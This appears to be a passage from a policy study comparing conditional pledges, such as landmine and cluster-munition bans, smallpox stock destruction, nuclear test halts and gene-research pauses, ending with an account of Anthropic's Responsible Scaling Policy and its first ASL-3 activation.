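The Army is meanwhile improving the older technology. In 2001 the committee used a mixed version of the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from a vehicle or helicopter, as its standard for judging alternatives. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that soldiers tested a driverless Volcano in May 2026, and that it laid two minefields without human help. The vehicle-mounted Volcano can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. One version carries only antitank mines, which the convention allows, so the test was not necessarily a return to antipersonnel mines.

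Presidents of both parties have so far *kept* the promise in Bush's 2004 policy to stop using persistent mines, and the 2025 memorandum repeats it. All activated American mines must be built to destroy themselves within 30 days. The promise had a deadline, and the substitute was already in American stockpiles when Bush made the promise. It also required a much smaller sacrifice than joining the treaty.

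### Finland joins, buys replacements and leaves

Finland had a stronger military case for mines than the United States did. It shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and relies on conscripts, who can quickly learn to lay simple mines. It first planned to join the convention in 2006, but in 2004 the government put this off until 2012, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*.

Finland's 2004 decision tied joining the mine ban treaty to buying replacement weapons. Finland would destroy its mines by the end of 2016 and buy the replacements between 2009 and 2016, with extra money in the defence budget. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the bill that later proposed withdrawal, recounts this history. Officials from the defence and foreign ministries and the armed forces had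 studied the question together but could not agree on recommendations. Their final report set out two positions, and the armed forces did not recommend giving up the mines.

The United States had made joining the Mine Ban Treaty depend on finding alternatives to landmines. Finland chose a date for joining and paid for replacements to arrive around then, without requiring anyone to certify that they were as good as mines. It joined in January 2012, with almost five years of planned purchases still to be made.

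*Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), from the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee, lists what the money bought. An additional €200 million went on drones, night-vision equipment, better antitank mines, directional charges and devices to hinder mine clearance, among other things. Another €100 million from the ordinary defence budget helped pay for heavy rocket launchers. Their ammunition includes cargo rounds, which release smaller munitions in flight, so Finland partly replaced anti-personnel mines with launchers that can fire another controversial weapon. Landmine Monitor reports that in 2008 Finland declined to sign the treaty banning cluster munitions, and that its military said then that cost and other factors would make replacing them impossible.

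Finland had 1,029,763 banned mines when it was preparing to join the mine ban treaty. It kept about 16,000 for training, as the treaty allows, and finished destroying the rest in August 2015, almost a year ahead of the treaty's deadline (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2015). The destruction cost about €220,000, or roughly 20 cents a mine, while the replacements cost nearly €300 for each mine given up.

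Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 that it would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026. Its armed forces have started procuring new mines and expect the first models in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026).

It seems fair to classify Finland's promise as *kept*, then *withdrawn*. Finland joined the treaty on the date it had set, destroyed its stocks early, stayed in for more than thirteen years and then left by the treaty's own procedure. The United States did much the same with the ABM Treaty, and the same verdict seems fair there.

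A sceptic could reply that the replacements never did what mines did and that Finland had joined on a pretence, and there is some support for this. The Finnish Government now says that the purchases succeeded, but that it was clear from the start they could not replace everything. A mine needs no one to fire it, can close an area for a long time, and frightens soldiers who only suspect it is there. The government thinks drones supplement mines but do not replace them.

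But Finland's defence needs had also changed. In 2003 the Finnish working group wrote that antipersonnel mines would matter less if the country stopped planning for a large-scale invasion. In 2012 the government thought the threat of large-scale military force was small. By 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it was preparing for a large-scale war lasting years. Equipment that was good enough for the threat Finland saw in 2012 could be inadequate for such a war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also moved to leave the treaty at about the same time, which suggests that fear of Russia mattered more than any fault in Finland's purchases.

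The parliamentary committee went further and said the government's public messages should present Russia's aggression as the only reason for withdrawal. This was public relations advice, so it deserves some caution. Experience with the technology also played a part in the withdrawal. The same committee reported that sensor-controlled explosives in Ukraine had proved expensive, complicated and easy to jam, while ordinary mines worked even when communications failed.

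The treaty's rules may have brought forward Finland's decision to leave. A country at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. This rule is meant to hold countries to the ban in wartime, but it also gives a country that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, a member, tried to suspend its obligations instead of withdrawing, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb said that Finland faced no immediate military threat. If Finland had waited for one, it might have been too late to leave.

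Finland's next mines may differ from those it destroyed. The parliamentary committee expects modern mines to need remote control, some ability to recognise targets, and reliable ways of switching off and on again. Finland may now build mines using much the same technology that the American committee wanted in 2001 for alternatives to mines.

### Cluster munitions and the one percent rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In May 2008 more than a hundred countries agreed on the text of a treaty banning most such weapons. The United States did not join, and three weeks later its defence secretary, Robert Gates, issued a policy that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, senior commanders would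 have to approve any use of munitions with a higher failure rate.

This standard was much clearer than "suitable alternatives" because it had a date and a number that testers could measure. Bomblets fail more often in mud, snow or trees than on a hard test range, however, so the number depends on conditions. The standard was also demanding. Almost the whole American stockpile failed it, and Gates gave the armed services ten years to replace that stockpile.

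The US military found alternatives to some of its cluster munitions. By 2018 the Army was buying a guided rocket that sprays about 180,000 tungsten fragments over its target and contains no bomblets, so it cannot leave any behind. The Army had no comparable replacement for its artillery shells. The Air Force had a bomb with heat-seeking submunitions that the Pentagon said met its standard for unexploded submunitions, but the manufacturer decided in 2016 to stop making it.

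On 30 November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, cancelled the deadline. Commanders could keep using the old weapons until the Pentagon had enough better ones, and he set no date for this. New purchases would still have to meet stricter standards. North Korea had tested its longest-range missile that same week, and the Pentagon considered cluster munitions important for stopping a large ground attack on South Korea. The policy must have been in preparation before the test, but the timing shows why the promise had become harder to keep. It required the Army to discard shells it might need in a war that looked less remote than in 2008.

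The Defense Department withdrew Gates's promise thirteen months before it fell due. The lack of a replacement shell was a real problem, but ten years is a long time to develop one, and the armed services knew that the department could remove the deadline it had set. No other country had given up anything in return, so none could hold the United States to the promise.

The United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023. American law barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, but President Biden waived the restriction. The Pentagon put the rate for these shells at no more than 2.35 percent, based on tests it did not publish. Mine clearers have often reported rates of 10 percent or more for similar weapons on battlefields. A common American type holds 72 bomblets, so a thousand shells would leave about 720 unexploded at a failure rate of 1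 percent, 1,700 at 2.35 percent and 7,200 at 10 percent.

Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine mainly because Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells and Western factories could not make them fast enough. The Pentagon had spent years looking for a safer cluster shell, which would have removed the legal obstacle to the transfer. But most of the need for cluster shells would have disappeared if there had been enough ordinary ones.

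The United States remains outside the treaty, and Shanahan's policy sets no deadline for it to stop using the old munitions. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

### Smallpox: the technology arrives and the virus stays

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. The last natural case was in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. Laboratories destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, or sent them to one of two official collections, now held at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

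In May 1990 the American health secretary, Louis Sullivan, told the World Health Assembly that the United States would destroy its smallpox samples once scientists had read the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers could then use the sequence instead of live samples to study the virus or identify a new outbreak. WHO's experts aimed for destruction by the end of 1993, and American and Russian scientists had sequenced the first strains by about that time.

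The United States kept its samples even after the work Sullivan had named was finished. Some scientists now argued that a sequence could not explain how the virus caused disease, and military officials worried that other countries had secret stocks. Sullivan had not made destruction conditional on WHO agreeing on a date, though American officials could say that they were waiting for one. His promise is one of the few in this field that was plainly broken.

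In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying all remaining stocks of smallpox virus on 30 June 1999, subject to a final vote. The delay was meant to give governments time to agree, but it gave opponents time to organise. Reports of a huge Soviet programme to make weapons from smallpox had alarmed US officials, and in March 1999 a panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that scientists would need live virus to develop antiviral drugs. The next month Clinton decided to keep the American stock. In May, a few weeks before the deadline, the Assembly postponed destruction.

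| Year | What the Assembly decided | What destruction was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy on 30 June 1999, after a final vote | Broader agreement among governments |
| 1999 | Keep the stocks until 2002 at the latest | Research on drugs, better vaccines and the virus itself |
| 2002 | Keep them with no fixed end date | Research results that would allow agreement on a date |
| 2007 | Review all the research in 2010 | The results of the review |
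| 2011 | Reaffirm that the stocks should go, and discuss a date in 2014 | Completion of essential research |
| 2014 | Set no date | Further advice, including on making the virus artificially |
| 2019 | Set no date | Continuing research and discussion |

The 1999 research programme produced most of what its supporters had asked for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which stops the virus from spreading between cells. In 2019 it approved a vaccine that cannot multiply in the body and is therefore safer for people with weak immune systems. In 2021 it approved a second drug, brincidofovir, which interferes with the copying of the virus's DNA. Scientists had also sequenced dozens of strains and developed several diagnostic tests.

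Supporters of keeping the virus reply that the evidence for these products is weaker than it looks. Nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients, so the FDA relied on studies of animals infected with related viruses. In 2024 two large trials found that tecovirimat did not heal the sores of patients with mpox, a related disease, any faster than a placebo. Smallpox might respond differently, especially if doctors started treatment early, but the results weaken the claim that the problem is solved. The virus could also evolve resistance to a drug. New drugs or antibodies would need testing against the smallpox virus itself at some stage.

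The evidence on testing is less favourable to them than this suggests. Variola naturally infects only humans. Researchers have made monkeys ill with it by injecting enormous doses into their veins, but the resulting disease differs from ordinary smallpox, and the FDA ended up relying on monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits. Live variola was still useful for checking that the drugs stopped it in cell cultures. In 2013 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that researchers no longer needed live virus for vaccines or diagnostic tests, though a majority still wanted it for work on drugs.

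Hidden stocks are a real possibility. In 2014 workers clearing out a cold room near Washington found six forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. If American officials could lose track of samples on a government campus, other countries may have done so too, or may have kept some on purpose. Vaccines and drugs would stop an outbreak from such stocks, and the official collections help only to the extent that they lead to better ones.

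A newer argument concerns synthesis. In 2017, Canadian researchers led by David Evans announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of variola, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. Variola's sequence is public, so a skilled team could probably do the same with smallpox. Those who want to keep the virus conclude that destroying the two collections would no longer make the world safe from it. Their opponents conclude that governments have less need to store the virus, since they could recreate it in an emergency. Both are right about the technology, but the second argument seems to me to underestimate the politics, because a government that remade a virus it had destroyed would cause alarm in the middle of that emergency.

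The case for destruction rests mainly on the risk of accidents and on trust. The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 2019 a gas explosion caused a fire at Vector, though Russian officials said no dangerous material was in the area. WHO inspects both sites regularly, and a leak is unlikely in any one year, but most people have never been vaccinated. Only two countries may now hold the virus, which many other governments resent. Destruction would allow a simpler rule that nobody may hold it, so anyone found with it could not claim to have it legally.

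On balance, the case for keeping the virus has weakened since 1999, because the most important research is done. The remaining case is still enough to prevent a decision, because the Assembly prefers to act by consensus and the two countries that hold the virus take part in forming it. The 1999 deadline was withdrawn and replaced by a promise to destroy the virus once essential research is complete. That promise is still open because governments have never agreed on a list of the research that must be completed.

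### Late technology and moving goals

Missing technology partly explains the failures on landmines and cluster munitions. The Army had no substitute for mixed minefields in 2004 or for its cluster shells in 2017. Smallpox is the clearest case of new conditions being added after the required technology arrived. Destruction of the virus has been delayed first for a genetic sequence, then for a drug and a better vaccine, and now for further drugs and for answers to the problem that the virus could be synthesized.

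| Promise | Due | Technology at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to join the landmine ban | 2006 | One substitute well advanced, none for mixed systems | Withdrawn in 2004 |
| US to stop using persistent mines | End of 2010 | Self-destructing mines already in stock | Kept |
| Finland to join the landmine ban | 2012 | Replacements partly delivered, the rest funded | Kept, then withdrawn |
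| US to stop using unreliable cluster munitions | End of 2018 | Ready for rockets but not for shells | Withdrawn in 2017 |
| US to destroy its smallpox virus | After sequencing, about 1993 | First sequences complete | Broken |
| World Health Assembly to destroy all stocks | June 1999 | No approved drug | Withdrawn in 1999, replaced by an open-ended promise |

The American landmine pledge belongs partly in both groups. Without waiting to see whether the substitutes would be ready, Bush replaced the goal of joining the treaty with the goal of using safer mines, which the United States already had.

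Theory suggests that promises should hold better when both sides can observe the trigger, but these cases give that only modest support. The cluster munitions deadline and the completion of the smallpox virus's genetic sequence were both easy to observe. That made it easy to see that the United States had changed course, but it did not create a serious penalty for doing so. An outside judge did not help much with smallpox either, because it could act only with the agreement of the countries holding the virus.

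How hard a promise was to keep when it came due seems to explain more. The United States lost little by giving up persistent mines, because it had better ones in its depots. Finland paid about €300 million, but it had planned for the expense, and in 2012 few of its politicians expected a large war. Meeting the cluster munitions deadline would have emptied American depots during a crisis with North Korea. This is only a pattern, because there are just six promises and governments chose which ones to make.

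Research programs also create supporters of further research. WHO reasonably asked the scientists who had developed the smallpox drugs whether the work was finished, and they could always name another useful experiment. Finland avoided this problem by first setting a date for giving up its landmines, then letting its armed forces buy the best replacements they could in the time available.

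## Comparison cases: atomic control, nuclear testing and gene research

In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons before its scientists knew how to maintain warheads without tests, much as Finland gave up its landmines before it had all the replacements. The United States has not resumed testing. In 1974 biologists postponed some gene-splicing experiments until they had a way to contain the results, then went ahead. An earlier American offer to give up the atomic bomb once international control was working never became a treaty.

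### Control first or disarmament first

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, observed that people had eventually found a defence against every earlier weapon, but that for this one "adequate defense does not exist", so protection would have to come from international control.

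He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant in the world, and license and inspect the rest. No government could lawfully run a dangerous plant itself, so if inspectors found one doing so, they would know it was cheating without having to work out what the plant was for. Once an "adequate system for control" was operating, with punishments that no great power could veto, bomb-making would stop and the United States would dispose of its stock.

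Baruch did not say what would count as adequate. The authority's charter would set out stages, and the United States would hand over information and control as the world reached each one. But he made the offer subject to the system "becoming fully effective, as we finally work it out", and to American constitutional procedure, which gave Congress a say. An unwilling administration could have delayed for years by judging that the system was not yet fully effective.

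Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Australia's delegates reported in a cable home (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*) that governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of signing. They would consider how to enforce the ban only after that, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

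| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Agree on an international authority and on penalties | Ban making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over dangerous plants in stages | Destroy all existing bombs |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Work out how to enforce the ban |
| Who punishes cheats | The international community, with no veto | Each government, inside its own borders |

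Each government wanted the other to take an irreversible step first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs that it could use against them. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for only a signed promise.

Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, thought signatures were worth little. In a debate reported in Papers Past's *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had gone on to build up large stocks. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said the basic issue was inspection. A parliamentary paper held by the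 National Library of New Zealand contains the opposite complaint, which was also fair, that the Baruch Plan "postponed everything essential" by making the elimination of the bomb depend on difficult and slow conditions.

The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of the year, ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto then kept the Security Council from adopting them.

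The offer was never agreed, and a better sequence of steps might not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either. The delay also increased the number of bombs the United States would have had to give up, from about ten in 1946 to well over a hundred by the time the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

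### Stopping nuclear tests before there was a substitute

The United States conducted its most recent nuclear test under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. Nine days later President George Bush signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a nine-month testing halt that he did not want. After the halt, the government could carry out up to 15 more tests, mainly to check safety and reliability, until the end of September 1996. After that, the law banned testing "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

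President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never used the 15 tests. He also ordered a programme, Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, to keep the existing warheads working without nuclear tests. Technicians take warheads apart to look for ageing and replace worn parts. Physicists carry out subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also build computer models of an exploding warhead and check them against records of the country's 1,054 past tests.

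Little of this was ready in August 1995, when Clinton decided to seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. The Independent reported that he had turned down a Pentagon request for tests with yields of up to 500 tonnes of TNT, intended to ensure that the weapons stayed safe. In his announcement, *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could replace testing, but admitted he could not rule out that it would fall short.

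He therefore attached six conditions to American membership, which International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet* lists as "safeguards". The government would

- run the stewardship programme, including a broad range of experiments;
- keep the weapons laboratories modern enough to attract and retain good scientists;
- maintain a basic ability to test again;
- improve its methods of detecting other countries' tests;
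- improve its intelligence on foreign nuclear weapons; and
- be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a warhead type they considered critical.

Clinton's landmine pledge three years later had the opposite structure. The armed forces would keep their mines until someone showed that a substitute was good enough, whereas the laboratories would do without tests unless someone showed that their substitute was inadequate. Evidence about a new technology is usually ambiguous for years, and during that time the landmine pledge leaves the weapon in service while the testing arrangement leaves the restraint in place.

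Conservative critics thought the second arrangement was reckless. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that a stockpile of reliable weapons "cannot be maintained without testing" and concluded that Clinton had in effect committed the country to unilateral nuclear disarmament.

### The Senate's doubts

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Approval required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. One of the main objections was that nobody could be sure the stockpile stewardship program would keep US warheads reliable without nuclear tests.

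The week before the vote, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators that the government had spent $28 billion on the stewardship programme since 1992 and that "it's working now". The directors of the three weapons laboratories were cautiously optimistic but voiced concerns, International Information Programs reported from the hearing. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, expected confidence in the warheads to keep falling until the programme matured in about 2010. By then, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, stewardship "might begin to arrest that decline".

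In a debate speech reproduced on GovInfo, a senator asked whether the country should stake its deterrent on an "unvalidated simulation regime". He said the laboratory directors had admitted that only nuclear explosions could validate it. This was a serious objection because it meant the United States could not fully check the substitute without doing what the treaty banned. Supporters could answer that the models could be checked against old test records, but those records came from young warheads rather than the old ones that caused the worry.

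The programme has fared better than its critics expected. In 2006, for example, the laboratories concluded that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 to 100 years, much longer than many people had feared. Congress made annual assessments a legal requirement in 2002. The head of each laboratory must assess the warheads that laboratory is responsible for, and the commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters that would use them, must also make an assessment. None of these assessments has led a president to order a test. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Senate that the laboratory heads and the commander had again certified the stockpile as reliable, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

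The laboratories that assess the warheads depend on stewardship money, so they have a reason to report that stewardship works. However, their directors were publicly uneasy in 1999, when optimism would have helped the treaty, and the Strategic Command commander, another assessor, would suffer most if a warhead failed. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the nominee for that post endorsed the latest certification in March 2026.

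The treaty has not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them have not ratified it. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The American halt is therefore a policy that a president can reverse. Even the 1992 law stopped applying once India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* noted. Clinton and his successors kept the halt in place anyway, so, as with Russia and START I, the government did not act on a condition that had released it.

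### The order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, minutes before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately. An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, told CNN that "nobody saw this coming." CNN also reported that energy officials hoped to talk the White House out of explosive tests.

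Wright said within days that people in Nevada need not worry about a "mushroom cloud" because the tests would involve new systems, not nuclear explosions, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Trump gave a different account on television. A Senate bill, the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), would require Congress to approve any explosive test. Putin had already said Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

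In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020 at its old Lop Nur test site. According to NNSA (2026), China set off the device inside a large underground chamber, which muffles the shock. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, explained in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the international monitoring network's data on the event are inconclusive. Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting the site, but the test-ban treaty allows such visits only once it is in force.

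"On an equal basis" is also a condition, and it is harder to check than the one in the 1992 law. India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests were public knowledge. Judging whether China tested in 2020 requires interpreting a faint seismic signal, and the American president decides how to interpret it.

The United States had not carried out an explosive nuclear test when Kimball spoke on 9 October 2026. In March, the State Department's senior arms control official had said that the government was still working out how to implement the order, and did not rule out full-scale tests. In May, Wright saw no technical need for them but thought a president might have "other reasons". On 30 September, NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. The following week, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*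 that Washington was pressing Beijing for mutual visits. If the two governments agree on visits to test sites, they will be able to judge each other's conduct more easily than they can now.

### Why the testing halt has lasted

The halt in nuclear testing has lasted partly because breaking it takes effort. The government needs two to three years to prepare a test, while a president can continue the halt by doing nothing. Disarmament promises usually require a government to act, by giving up weapons it would otherwise keep.

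In return, the laboratories also got funding for supercomputers, large lasers and the careers of thousands of scientists, as Clinton's second safeguard had promised. By about 2000 stewardship cost $4.5 billion a year. Unlike the smallpox researchers, who needed the virus to continue their work, these scientists have work because there are no tests, and they can tell a president with some authority that tests are unnecessary.

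The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for the halt in testing. Washington had no urgent need for new warhead designs in the 1990s, and its rivals also stopped testing, the Soviet Union in 1990 and China, as far as anyone has proved, in July 1996. The halt might have lasted even with a much poorer programme. This explanation has become less convincing as relations have worsened. An American president has now asked for tests, and China is building up its arsenal. It is too early to say that the halt has survived this, but the yearly certificates have made it very hard to argue for testing on the grounds that the warheads might not work.

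### Gene splicing: a pause with a way out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA that multiplies inside another. They usually inserted it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them worried about what might happen if an altered strain escaped.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter also proposed a way to end the pause. It asked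 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed the idea that made this workable, which was to supplement better laboratories with bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

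NIH turned these principles into rules in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory run with care, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. It also set three levels of containment for the bacteria themselves. At the middle level, EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Cloning assorted mouse DNA, for instance, required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain.

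No such strain existed yet. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had set out to make one after the Asilomar conference and found it harder than participants had expected. His team bred bacteria that could not build their cell walls without a chemical absent from the human gut. Some survived anyway by producing a sticky coat, so the team removed that ability too. Curtiss named the result chi 1776 after the American bicentennial, and NIH certified it for EK2 work at the end of 1976.

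Researchers did find the wait frustrating. Early in 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a carrier molecule that NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. This embarrassing breach violated the rules that followed the pause, but biologists seem to have observed the pause itself throughout.

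NIH relaxed its requirements from 1979, after experiments in the late 1970s suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. In some of these experiments, mice received bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus. Officials removed conditions in response to this evidence, whereas in the smallpox case each scientific advance led to a further condition.

The 1974 promise was kept. The EK2 standard set a numerical threshold, and an agency that was not doing the experiments decided whether a strain met it. The people who had to produce the weakened strain were also impatient to get back to work, and they would have had to keep waiting if they failed. The Pentagon, by contrast, lost nothing if its search for landmine alternatives failed.

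The arrangement had limits. NIH's rules bound only the researchers it funded, although companies mostly followed them. The Asilomar meeting set aside the question of using the technique for weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting a large programme to develop such weapons.

### Virus research: pauses that waited for a policy

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and written a policy.

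The pause lasted three years. Advisers commissioned a long study of the risks and held public meetings, and in December 2017 the health department introduced a system in which a panel would review proposed projects before they were funded. NIH lifted the pause the same day. The government had kept its promise to produce a policy.

But the new system changed who approved the research more than how safely anyone could do it. Biologists could weaken *E. coli* because they needed it only as a container for other DNA. In the disputed virus research, scientists wanted to study the dangerous properties themselves, so there was no obvious equivalent of chi 1776. People who had thought the work too risky in 2014 had little reason to change their minds in 2017. The panel then reviewed only a handful of projects, which critics took as a sign that officials defined the risky category too narrowly. The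 dispute over whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident made compromise even harder.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and an end to such funding in China and other countries he considered poorly supervised. The pause was to last until the White House science office replaced the existing policy, which it had 120 days to do. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. Although a policy should be easier to deliver than a new strain of bacteria, officials first have to agree on which experiments are too dangerous, and they had been arguing about that for more than ten years.

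### How much did anyone give up?

A sceptic can say that the testing halt and the gene-splicing pause held because they required little sacrifice. The United States had carried out more than half of all the nuclear tests in history and had the best computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would help Russia and China to catch up, and the Foreign Service Journal (2026) makes the same point. On this view, the halt protects an American lead. Some disarmament campaigners go further. The Western States Legal Foundation's *Reclaiming the Comprehensive Test Ban* describes stewardship as a way of pursuing nuclear advantage under another name.

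The biologists gave up even less. Most of them waited about seven months, and by regulating themselves they helped prevent stricter laws. Several members of Congress proposed such laws in 1977, but none passed.

Much of this is right, and it fits the evidence from landmines, where the promises that were easy to keep when they came due were also the best kept. But the promises on testing and gene research looked harder to keep beforehand. In 1995 the Pentagon thought it needed more tests, and many of the senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 believed it would slowly ruin the deterrent. Berg's group did not know in 1974 that the hazards would turn out to be small. These promises became easy to keep partly because people spent years, and in the case of stewardship tens of billions of dollars, making them so.

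Neither group gave up the capability itself, which is the harder part of the objection. The United States stopped testing warheads but kept thousands of them, and the biologists kept their technique and soon built an industry on it. Baruch's plan would have required the United States to hand over its most powerful weapon, but only after an international authority was working inside the Soviet Union.

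## The record of AI companies' conditional promises

In September 2023 the American AI company Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if the means of containing them were not ready. The promise was much like the one the gene-splicing biologists had made in 1974, except that they had asked their whole field to wait with them. Anthropic made its promise alone, and keeping it might mean halting work on its main product while its rivals carried on.

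### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic put the promise in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which worked in four steps.

1. Anthropic named a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It listed the safeguards that a model with this capability would need. These included filters to block dangerous requests, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.
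3. It tested its models regularly to see how close they were to the capability.
4. If a model got there, Anthropic had to have the safeguards in place before going further. If they were not ready, it would pause.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 models needed ASL-2, and the next level was ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

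Anthropic built a safety margin into its tests. It tracked each model's effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, and would test again whenever this grew fourfold. The tests had to identify any model within a factor of six of the danger threshold, so the effective compute of a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next test without reaching the threshold.

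Anthropic described this policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the British research group GovAI. The trigger was a capability that had to be inferred from test results, which is harder than counting missile silos. Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results, and could rewrite the policy with its board's approval.

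### Safeguards on time, requirements trimmed

Anthropic first had to keep the promise in May 2025, when it was preparing to release a model called Claude Opus 4. Its staff were not sure that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but they could no longer rule it out. Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards and released the model with them on 22 May.

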